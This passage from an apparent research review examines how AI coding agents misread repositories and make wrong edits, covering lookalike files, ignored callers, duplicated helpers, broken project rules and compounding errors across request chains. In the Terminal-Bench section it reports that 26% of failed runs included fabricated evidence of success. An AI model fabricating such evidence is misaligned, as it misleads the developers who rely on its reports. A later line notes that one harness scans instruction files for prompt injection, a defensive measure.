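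With the line removed, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs on the second project. No document mentioned the folder any more, but they inferred it from the way the rest of the code was arranged. With the line corrected, no agent used the old path.

The outdated test command was especially misleading because it appeared to succeed without running any tests. The folder it named no longer existed, but the agents had shortened the output in a way that made the shell report success. In 19 of 40 runs with this command, Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests. Sonnet usually noticed and found the right tests within a few calls. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, with or without the outdated lines.

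## Which reading shortcuts lead to wrong edits?

Agents fixed almost every planted bug even when an instruction file named the wrong folder, so a misleading cue doesn't always lead to a wrong edit. The edit goes wrong when the agent also skips the step that would have exposed the mistake. Research on failed and rejected patches suggests six ways this can happen.

Failed runs often edit the right files. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three agents' patches with the human fixes. The table gives the share of runs that changed every file in the human fix.

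| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, failed runs | SWE-bench Verified, failed runs | SWE-bench Verified, successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 79.8% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| SWE-agent | 81.4% | 59.3% | 92.2% |
| Prometheus | 72.5% | 67.1% | 95.8% |

The paper's abstract gives figures only for Lite. On Verified, 33% to 41% of failed runs missed at least one file, so finding the code was still part of the problem for these agents, whose models date from 2024 and 2025. The other failed runs changed the right files but got something else wrong.

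### Editing a lookalike

An agent can edit code because it has the right name, without checking whether the program runs it. In the refund repository, it might correct the rates in `legacy/discount.py` or rewrite `refunds/simple.py`. No existing test fails, and customers get the same refunds as before.

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who made the structure of repositories misleading but kept the tasks and the programs' behaviour the same. The misleading structure must therefore have caused the extra failures. But because that structure was artificial, the results don't measure how often agents edit lookalikes in ordinary work.

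Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5, running in the SWE-agent harness, read the right functions but mostly edited other code in 20.9% of its 163 failures on SWE-bench Verified. Some of those edits may have been to code that looked similar to the right functions. Others were probably attempts to fix the bug elsewhere in the code.

A quick check is to put a deliberate error in the suspected file and request a refund. If the refund still goes through, the shop doesn't run that file.

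### Changing a function without reading its callers

Suppose the agent finds the right handler and knows about the whole-cents rule, but puts the rounding inside the live `apply_discount`. This fixes refunds but can change checkout totals, because `checkout.py` calls the same function. If the checkout rounds only the total, four 1,999-cent items with a 15% discount used to cost 6,797 cents (4 × 1,699.15 = 6,796.6, rounded up). Now that each price is rounded first, they cost 6,796 cents (4 × 1,699). The repository has no test for the checkout, so the change could go unnoticed.

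A search for `apply_discount` before the edit would have found `checkout.py`. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a harness that runs this kind of search automatically before an agent changes a function's interface or deletes a file. The agent then inspects each place the search found and records what it did there or why no change was needed.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tested a related idea. Their tool works out which tests depend on which source files and saves the result as a text file that the agent can search. They ran a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted the tests that had passed before the agent's patch and failed after it:

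| What the agent received | Tests broken |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary prompt | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) |
| Instructions to write tests first | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) |
| The same instructions and the list of dependent tests | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |

The 70% reduction in broken tests comes almost entirely from two tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the agent broke all 322 tests in one task and all 80 in the other. With the list, it broke 12 tests in the first and submitted no patch for the second. Without those two tasks, the agent broke 160 tests with the ordinary prompt and 143 with the list. The number of patches that broke at least one test also hardly changed, at 26 of 86 with the ordinary prompt and 25 of 74 with the list. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the list prevents ordinary breakages, though it may prevent an occasional very large one.

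*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) reports 106 model-written refactorings in which the researchers' software detected at least one broken caller. Of these, 78 broke more than one caller, and 17 broke between 21 and 50.

*Update from Hell* (2026) tested agents on upgrading a project's outside libraries. Agents sometimes identified the relevant change in a library but missed some of the project's functions that relied on the old behaviour. Four configurations of GPT-5.5 all failed on 52.7% of the tasks whose tests involved changes in behaviour, compared with 17.0% of the tasks that needed only new test data or set-up. The tasks involving behaviour changes may also have been harder for other reasons.

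Callers can depend on the kinds of error a function reports, as well as its name and result. In a case from *WideSWE* (2026), an agent switched part of the PHP framework Symfony to a new function for creating objects. The new function reported its own kinds of error, and the agent's code passed them on unchanged, although existing callers expected Symfony's errors.

### Writing a new helper where one exists

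An agent that never looks for an existing discount function may write its own, for example by copying the current rates into `by_item.py` and calculating the discount there. Every test passes and every refund is correct until someone changes the rates in `pricing/discount.py`. After that, refunds on new purchases still use the old rates, so they don't match what customers paid.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers built 75 series of five related requests on well-known Python libraries and ran four models on them in two harnesses. Each request had a reference solution that called existing functions, some from the original library and some that the agent had written for earlier requests. They recorded whether the agent read each of these functions and whether its new code called them.

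Agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions on the first request but only 35.4% on the fifth, counting a function as read if they saw even one line of it. They read nearly all of their own earlier functions throughout, yet the share they called fell from 83.9% on the second request to 69.1% on the fifth. Failing to read code therefore only partly explains why agents didn't reuse it, since they also rewrote code they had just opened.

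A series counted as duplicated once the agent had bypassed a function and written code that called at least 80% of the same functions as the original. The share of duplicated series rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. Because a series stays counted once it is duplicated, this share can only rise. A constant 13.8% chance of duplication at each request would bring it to about 52% after five (1 − 0.862⁵). The agents kept adding duplicates, but the figures don't show that they did so more often as the work went on.

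Ma and colleagues then changed what one agent, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, learned about its earlier work:

| What the request included | Own functions reused | Series with duplicates at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of earlier functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The full source of the earlier work | 29.2% | 94.7% |

A short list worked far better than the full code, but only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain much of the difference. A drawback of the list was that the agent read fewer of the library's own functions with it (35.1%) than with no information at all (55.5%).

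There is less evidence that agents repeat existing code more than people do. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, using embeddings to compare each new function with those already in the project. The highest similarity in each pull request averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans. However, this is only one project, and a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match. Across a larger set of projects, reviewers' comments were, if anything, less negative on agents' pull requests than on human ones, so reviewers may not be catching the repetition.

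*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher because the software that matched the names missed many references. Humans' pull requests in the same repositories received similar comments, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups.

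An agent or reviewer could catch the duplicate in the refund repository by searching for "discount" before accepting any new discount calculation. An embedding search may work better when the existing function has an unexpected name.

### Breaking a rule that is visible only elsewhere

The agent now has the right handler and the right discount function, but it has not opened `tests/test_refunds.py`:

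```python
def refund(item, customer):
    return apply_discount(item.price, customer)
```

The customer's refund comes to 1,699.15 cents, which the bank rejects. Running the existing tests would reveal the mistake if one of them uses a discount that leaves a fraction of a cent, but many project rules have no test.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected coding rules from reviewers' comments on past changes. They matched 1,787 rules to 495 issues. Three language models then voted on whether each patch followed the rules that applied to it, and their verdicts agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but 36% to 43% of their patches broke at least one rule. In one Django task, the rule was to catch a single type of error when locking a file, but the agents'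 patch caught a much broader class.

Whether a patch passed the tests was only very weakly associated with whether it respected the constraints. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found no value above 0.12.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that an agent could have found in the code. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before it retries encoding a text, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second way of encoding text that called the same encoder without the repair, and its patch still passed all 18 functional checks.

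RepoNorm, a system by He, Zhang and colleagues, extracts a project's rules in advance and gives them to the agent as files. On 121 tasks with three models, this raised compliance by 7% to 11% in relative terms. The gain was 32% to 45% for rules about what a contribution must include, such as a changelog entry. The agents had therefore been breaking some rules because they didn't know them.

Agents also break constraints they have been told about. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the constraint along with the task, for example that an error message must name the unsupported data type. Each constraint had its own test, so the result did not depend on a model's judgement. Of 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) still broke the constraint. Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate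 fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and every other model's rate also stayed above 30%. That reduction might be partly due to having a second attempt.

Some rules are simple enough for software to enforce. In VS Code, for instance, layers may depend on one another only in certain directions. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a check that maps the imports and flags code that breaks such a rule, as happens when an agent puts a general helper next to its first caller instead of in a shared layer.

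### Misreading the right code

An agent can open every relevant file and still misunderstand one of them. The live `apply_discount` returns the discounted price. An agent that takes it to return the amount of the discount would write:

```python
return round(item.price - apply_discount(item.price, customer))
```

For the 1,999-cent item, the function now returns 300 cents instead of 1,699, but the whole-cents test passes. Calling `apply_discount` once with a known price, or working through one refund by hand, would expose the mistake.

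The largest body of evidence is the set of failures in which Kim and colleagues found that the agent had edited the right functions. The cut-off was at least half of the functions in the human fix. They sorted 914 of these failures, all from the SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Verified, with fixed rules:

| What happened | Share |
| --- | --- |
| At least three edits to the right file, none of them in the final patch | 29.1% |
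| An edit resembling the human fix, later overwritten or damaged | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missed special case | 7.9% |
| No edit despite apparent understanding | 1.8% |

Kim and colleagues call the first two groups coherence collapse. An agent that damages a nearly correct fix has not made a reading mistake, because it had already written most of the answer. In 30 of those 97 runs, an earlier edit matched the human change exactly or nearly. They resubmitted the five exact matches, and all passed the benchmark's tests. Saving a patch once it passes the available tests, before editing further, might rescue some of these runs.

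The third group is the closest to misreading, but its label is based only on the text of the edits. The rules count the agent's edits and measure how much their wording overlaps with the human fix. A patch with little overlap may come from an agent that misunderstood the function, or from one that understood it and wrote a faulty line. Two people who applied the rules to 100 failures agreed well on the broad groups (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the rules are clear, but it doesn't show that the group names match the causes of the failures.

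Majgaonkar and colleagues used a stricter measure, whether a run changed every function in the human fix, and got very different results. Only 14% to 16% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified did this, compared with 28% to 32% of successful runs. Since most successful runs also missed at least one of those functions, missing one is weak evidence that an agent misunderstood the code.

Individual runs show that an agent can reproduce a bug and still misjudge which part of the code is responsible. In a Django issue, fields restricted to a fixed set of choices returned an unexpected type. Prometheus solved it mainly by changing how a choice turns into text, which fitted the way Django already worked. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug, but SWE-agent tried to change how Python stores the values when it creates the class, and OpenHands changed the database queries and field validation.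 The failures that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined by hand agree with this, though all of this evidence comes from small, selected sets of cases.

### Doing what the request says when the cause lies elsewhere

Suppose a support worker had written the refund issue as "add a way for staff to correct a refund by hand". An agent could add an optional amount to `refunds/service.py`, and the feature would work as requested. But `by_item.py` would still ignore the discount, so staff would have to correct every affected refund. An agent that first ran an ordinary refund would see that it returned 1,999 cents for an item that cost 1,699, and could ask whether the support worker wanted that fixed instead.

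Bug reports can mislead agents when an error appears in one function but originates in another. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, where dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. The agents Prometheus and OpenHands both blamed how the function `apart` handled symbols. OpenHands's patch gave the expected output in its own tests but failed the benchmark's test of polynomial division. SWE-agent suspected the division and solved the task.

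Humans make this mistake too. Yu and colleagues trace a Django issue about duplicate query results. The first patch removed the duplicates with `distinct()` and passed every test. Developers later withdrew it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years until someone rewrote the query. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and got full credit from the benchmark.

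*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) includes a case where Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fixed only the symptoms that the current tests covered. These examples show that agents sometimes follow a request too literally when they edit code, but nobody has measured how often.

### How well the evidence supports each path

Some researchers run experiments in which they change what an agent sees and check whether its edits change. Others start from a bad patch and assign it a cause afterwards. The table ranks the six paths from strongest to weakest evidence.

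| Path | Best evidence | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a lookalike | Li and colleagues changed the structure but not the behaviour | A demonstrated cause of failure, in artificial repositories |
| Breaking a rule set elsewhere | RepoNorm supplied the missing rules | A demonstrated cause of some violations; many remain when the agent knows the rule |
| Rewriting an existing helper | Ma and colleagues recorded reading and reuse separately | Duplication is common, but often follows reading |
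| Ignoring callers | Alonso and colleagues listed the dependent tests | Real damage, with a cause that is mostly inferred |
| Misreading the right code | Kim and colleagues sorted 914 failures | A label assigned afterwards |
| Following the request too literally | Individual cases | A label assigned afterwards, with no rate |

This order reflects how well researchers have tested each path, not how common or harmful it is. Misreading the right code could easily cause more wrong edits than lookalikes do. Lookalikes are easier to test because an experimenter can add a decoy file to a repository, while there is no direct way to make a model misunderstand the code it reads.

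DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has published a list of nine failure patterns that also consists of labels. Its researchers built more than 15 applications by prompting five tools, including Cursor and Claude, and sorted hundreds of failures. They finished testing in November 2025. Three of the nine patterns overlap with the paths above:

- **Repeated code:** an agent writes the same set-up code in two functions instead of sharing it.
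- **Codebase awareness:** an agent edits the wrong component, or forgets one when it reorganises the code.
- **Business logic:** a shop gives 10% off orders over $40, and an agent takes 10% off each item over $40 instead.

The other six cover page layout, the program's stored state, databases, outside services, security and error handling. DAPLab reports, without giving counts, that failures increased as the projects grew. This would fit with agents reading a smaller share of the code.

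### Wrong edits with other causes

Maintainers may reject a patch that passes a benchmark's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with patches accepted for 34% of tasks would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark.

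The maintainers could give three reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. If a patch broke other code, the agent may have ignored a function's callers, and a low-quality patch may have broken a project rule. But the maintainers judged only the patches, so they couldn't tell what the agents had read. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

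Rejected pull requests are even weaker evidence of how agents read code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible signs of technical failure in only 126 of 353 rejected pull requests by agents (35.7%). The share was 47.8% for OpenAI Codex and 24.2% for Devin. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 600 rejections, the largest group was pull requests that reviewers had abandoned. Problems with the code accounted for 22%, mostly failed builds or tests.

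Reviewers often don't explain why they reject a pull request. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reason for 67.9% of the rejections in its sample. Sometimes a pull request goes unmerged even though nothing is wrong with the patch. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists cases in which another pull request had already fixed the bug.

Benchmarks can also mark a good patch as wrong, as with the test that required the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI explains that projects write such tests to check one specific change. Vague requests, like the one about late returns that didn't say how many days, cause another kind of failure that more careful reading cannot prevent.

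Finally, an agent may understand the problem but not finish the work. In one issue with Pylint, a Python checking tool, Prometheus correctly worked out that Pylint applied its list of ignored files too late. It then kept gathering information about the settings until it hit a limit, and never wrote a patch. *WideSWE* has a separate category for runs in which the agent recognises a necessary change but does not deliver it. More reading would not have helped in such runs.

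## What does an unnoticed misreading do to later changes?

Suppose an agent fixes the refund bug but imports `apply_discount` from the `legacy` folder, and no test catches the mistake. Weeks later, another agent has to show customers their refund amount before they confirm a return. It checks which discount code refunds use and finds that the live handler imports `legacy/discount.py`. That file is no longer dead code, so even an agent that follows the imports carefully has good reason to use the old rates again.

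The first agent could still have caught the wrong edit before its run ended, whichever of the six paths led to it. Its chances of doing so depend on how early the mistake happened and when it first became visible.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that scores only the final result. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. In each run they marked three points:

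- **The decisive error:** the mistake that, in hindsight, determined the failure.
- **Lock-in:** the step after which the agent never got back on course.
- **The first visible sign:** the step at which some output first exposed the problem.

The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and the first visible sign by about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was only one step. This differs from the gap of about five steps between the two medians because each median is calculated separately. About a fifth of the runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

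In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 treated the lack of output as success. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote the whole site. It discovered the mistake only at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

These labels depend on hindsight, since the annotators knew that each run had failed. Two people checked every label and agreed well, but both started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have increased their agreement. The restart experiments by Shen and colleagues avoid this problem and had similar results. In their 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later.

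Zhao and colleagues also classified the cause of each decisive error:

| Cause | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lacking the necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
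| Problems in the environment, and other causes | 9.4% |

They call the first five causes epistemic, because the agent already had access to the information it needed. These causes account for 57.9% of the decisive errors. That is an upper estimate for misunderstanding, since an agent can understand a requirement and later forget it. Unchecked assumptions and misread output account for about 35%, and many of those errors concerned the command-line environment rather than code.

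Agents also make mistakes in successful runs, and in 71% of those runs they recovered from at least one. They responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. The comparison is slightly biased against the failed runs, because it counts only responses before lock-in, and the first visible sign of an error often came later.

An observer doesn't easily catch these failures either. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs, it identified 18.2% of those that had already locked in, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's requirements. The agent's own report can be misleading too, as 26% of the failed runs included fabricated evidence of success.

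### Twenty requests in a row

A mistake that the agent doesn't fix before the run ends becomes part of the repository. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested what happens next with 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent started each request in a fresh conversation, with the repository as the previous request had left it. Hidden tests checked its work after every request, but the agent never learned the result. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each chain eight times.

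On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. If every request had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of getting all 20 right would be:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agents seem to have done better than independent steps would predict because the benchmark counts a chain as complete if the final repository passes all the hidden tests, even if the agent got a request wrong and repaired it later. Under a stricter count, in which every request must succeed at its own step and nothing may ever break, the agents completed 39%, which is the figure to compare with the predicted 36%.

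Cuadron and Gupta did a similar calculation with each model's own failure rate. Assuming this rate stayed constant, they predicted that Claude Opus 5.5 would complete 56.8% of the chains under the strict count, and it completed 55.7% on its first attempts. Their predictions were within three percentage points of the actual results for all ten models. Failures at a constant rate are therefore enough to explain the strict results, without assuming that one mistake leads to another. But the calculation stops at the first failure in each chain, so it cannot show whether that failure harms later requests.

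Within the chains, the agents completed 66% to 84% of requests, well below 95%. Much of that gap comes from failures in earlier requests, because a request doesn't count as complete while a test from an earlier one still fails. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

To measure the effect on new work, Cuadron and Gupta looked at the request after an unnoticed failure and counted only that request's own tests. For three models they also ran the same requests from the developers' code:

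| Model | Failed after a success | Failed after an unnoticed failure | Same requests, from the developers' code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Comparing the first two columns overstates the effect for Fable 5 and Astra, because the requests that followed a failure were harder to begin with. The last two columns still differ by 9 to 19 points, though Fable 5's difference could be due to chance. Unlike the agent's code, the developers' code is both correct and written by humans, and either factor could contribute to the difference.

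### Is agent code harder to build on, or already broken?

Cuadron and Gupta separated the two by giving agents code that had passed every hidden test so far, written either by the developers or by the agent, which had retried each request until it passed. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request was between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher with the agent's code than with the developers', and the difference was clear for only three models. The test could use only points in a project's history that the agent had reached, so it probably favours easier projects. The 95% for single requests is close to the success rates in this test and may be too high for the same reason.

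SWE-Maintain, the benchmark in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, contains 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, did every second and third task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The table gives the difference in percentage points when they built on their own:

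| State of the agent's earlier work | Tasks | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

The result in the last column is partly true by definition, because an agent that starts with a failing test must also repair it. The column for the new task alone is better evidence, and most of the harm in it also appears where the earlier work was already broken. Where the earlier work was not broken, excluding tasks that the agent had already solved by accident or that could not be checked changes the +2.3 to +2.7, with a range of uncertainty (−0.5 to +6.1) that includes zero. Misreading does not explain all of the broken starting points, because in 28% of them the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task.

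In a case that closely resembles the refund example, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a function to `python_unidiff`, a library that reads patches, so that the library would accept a patch as a string. The agent split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so its code failed the hidden tests. The next task needed the same conversion elsewhere, and the agent copied its faulty method. When it started from the developers' version instead, it solved that task correctly.

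In another case, an agent had to make `parse_crontab`, a scheduling library, work with Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 had. The developers redefined the missing names for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Code that the project added later used the old names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

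Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger disadvantage for agent code that passes tests. Their method, CodeThread, removes the bodies of functions that a benchmark task will later need to change and has an agent rewrite them. If the rewrite passes the existing tests, the agent attempts the original task once on the rewritten code and once on the human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations. Relative to human code, the differences ranged from −13.1 to +6.2 points, but each task had only one run per version, and the +6.2 comes from 16 tasks. The models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are older than most of those in the other two studies.

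Measures of the rewritten code's complexity and length did not predict where the next task failed, as they might have if agent code were simply harder to follow. A better predictor was whether the rewrite had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors, for example by returning a default value where the human version reported an error. Among tasks that succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the rewrite had made such a change. However, a judge model traced only 54 of 262 failures to behaviour changes of this kind.

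A changed error check that no test covers is closer to hidden damage than to unreadable code. The human version may also have had other advantages, because the models could remember some of these public projects and the developers wrote the final tests with their own code in mind. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains because a hidden test assumed the developers' earlier implementation.

Together, the three studies favour the explanation that the code is already broken, if "broken" includes faults that no existing test detects. None of them asked human programmers to build on agent code, so the findings apply only to agents as readers. Humans might find the code harder to understand.

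### Misunderstanding or a failure to check?

Cuadron and Gupta had a model label the causes of 4,787 failed requests. At the first failure in a chain, the most common cause (44%) was that the agent broke something the request did not ask it to change, usually behaviour it had added itself for an earlier request.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to make a project's decorators (wrappers that change what a function does) stackable. It checked the history for old behaviour it should keep, saw that the decorators were new and wrongly concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It had written them itself for request 8, in a conversation it could no longer see, and its redesign broke two of that request's tests.

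The labels are only a rough guide. In an earlier round, two judge models gave the same label to 55% of failures, and the main judge flagged a possible fault in the benchmark in a third of the 4,787 cases.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. But 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the mistake in its own tests. In the refund shop, it might write a test that expects the old rate.

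Asking another model to review the work helped little. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The models averaged 53% accuracy, compared with the 50% they would have scored by approving everything. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong implementations, while GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct ones. The cases were difficult because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already missed the error. Some implementations were wrong only because they broke an earlier request, which the reviewer may not have known about.

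An outside signal worked better. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. With these repairs, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points. In separate runs with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. The repaired mistakes may have been the easier ones, which would widen that gap.

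Starting a fresh conversation without the message that a mistake existed did not help, so the message itself made the difference. If an agent can repair a mistake after being told only that one exists, it could already understand the code well enough but had no reason to look again. This explains only some of the mistakes, since GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% after one message and 54% to 59% after up to eight. For the rest, the agent knew something was wrong but could not work out what.

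## Which project documents do agents read?

When GPT-5.6 broke the decorators it had written for an earlier request, it no longer had access to the conversation about that request. A note in the repository could have preserved information from that conversation. Projects have long kept documents for human readers, and many now also keep files for coding agents.

### Documents for people and for agents

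The refund shop has only a README. A larger project might have several of these:

| Document | Usual content | What the refund shop could put there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| README | What the project is and how to use it | The folder with the live discount code |
| Contributor guide | How to propose a change | "Run the tests before you open a pull request" |
| Architecture notes | The main parts and how they connect | `service.py` loads the handler listed in `handlers.json` |
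| Decision record | One decision and the reasons for it | Refunds are in whole cents because the bank rejects fractions |
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | Commands, background and rules for agents | "Import `apply_discount` from `pricing/`" |
| Rules file, such as `.cursorrules` | The same, in one tool's own format | The same |
| llms.txt | A list of a website's most useful pages for language models | A link to the shop's online refund guide |
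| Working notes | An agent's own plans and findings | "`simple.py` may be unused, check `handlers.json`" |

Teams keep decision records because code doesn't preserve the reasons behind it. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) describes how a record starts as a proposal, is accepted, and may later be replaced by a newer record, while its original text stays unchanged. Gholinejad argues that a more capable agent can infer more from code but can't recover a decision that left no trace in it. Gholinejad has built a documentation system around such records but reports no measurement of whether it helps.

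There is little evidence so far to support the advice to publish an llms.txt file. Gao and Chen (2026) point out in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* that the advice is based on intuition about how agents ought to behave, not on observation.

### AGENTS.md and its rivals

At first each tool read its own file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI and `.cursorrules` for Cursor. OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025 as an open format for any agent. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced that a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, would take over the format.

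Other tools have moved towards AGENTS.md. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that Cursor has dropped `.cursorrules` in favour of AGENTS.md, and that GitHub Copilot reads AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as well as its own file. Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026.

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. Among the 89 with the most stars, 59.6% did. Of the projects that added their first such file between January and August 2025, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% of those that added their first since May 2026.

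Of the 2,388 repositories with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, 1,540 have a CLAUDE.md that mostly points to AGENTS.md, and in 182 the reverse is true. Another 598 keep separate content in the two files, so agents may get different instructions depending on the harness. Some projects add files they don't strictly need. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that repositories with a Copilot file often added CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md later, although Copilot supports all three.

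### How instruction files reach the model

The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 deliver these files in two main ways.

- **At the start of a session.** Codex joins together the AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the folder it is working in, with the deepest one last. Claude Code collects CLAUDE.md files from the organisation, the user and the project.
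- **When the agent reaches a folder.** Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load the top-level file at the start, and add a subfolder's file once the agent reads something beneath it. Gemini CLI and Hermes also attach subfolder files to the output of tool calls.

Suppose the shop puts its whole-cents rule in `refunds/AGENTS.md`. Codex, started in the top folder, would not load that file automatically, so the agent would have to find it. Mistral Vibe would supply it as soon as the agent read `refunds/service.py`. Both tools would load the rule automatically if it were in the top-level file, but it would then take up context window space even when the task had nothing to do with refunds.

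Harnesses also differ in how they handle a project with several of these files. Hermes and OpenCode each go through a list of file names, use the first name that matches, and ignore the rest. Hermes scans each file for prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack the agent, and blocks the whole file if it finds a match.

### Documents in 557 real sessions

Gao and Chen studied what agents do with documents in 557 sessions that developers had chosen to share. They extracted 94,813 events, such as reading a file or running a test. Of these, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documents, and 56.7% of the sessions had at least one event involving a document.

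Their main figures combine reading with writing, which was nearly as common. Agents read or searched for documents 1,615 times and edited or created them 1,401 times. The table separates the two:

| Type of document | All document use | Reading and searching | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction files | 35.4% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% | 26.2% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
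| Configuration files | 6.8% | 12.1% | 0.7% |
| READMEs | 6.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Architecture notes and decision records | 4.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

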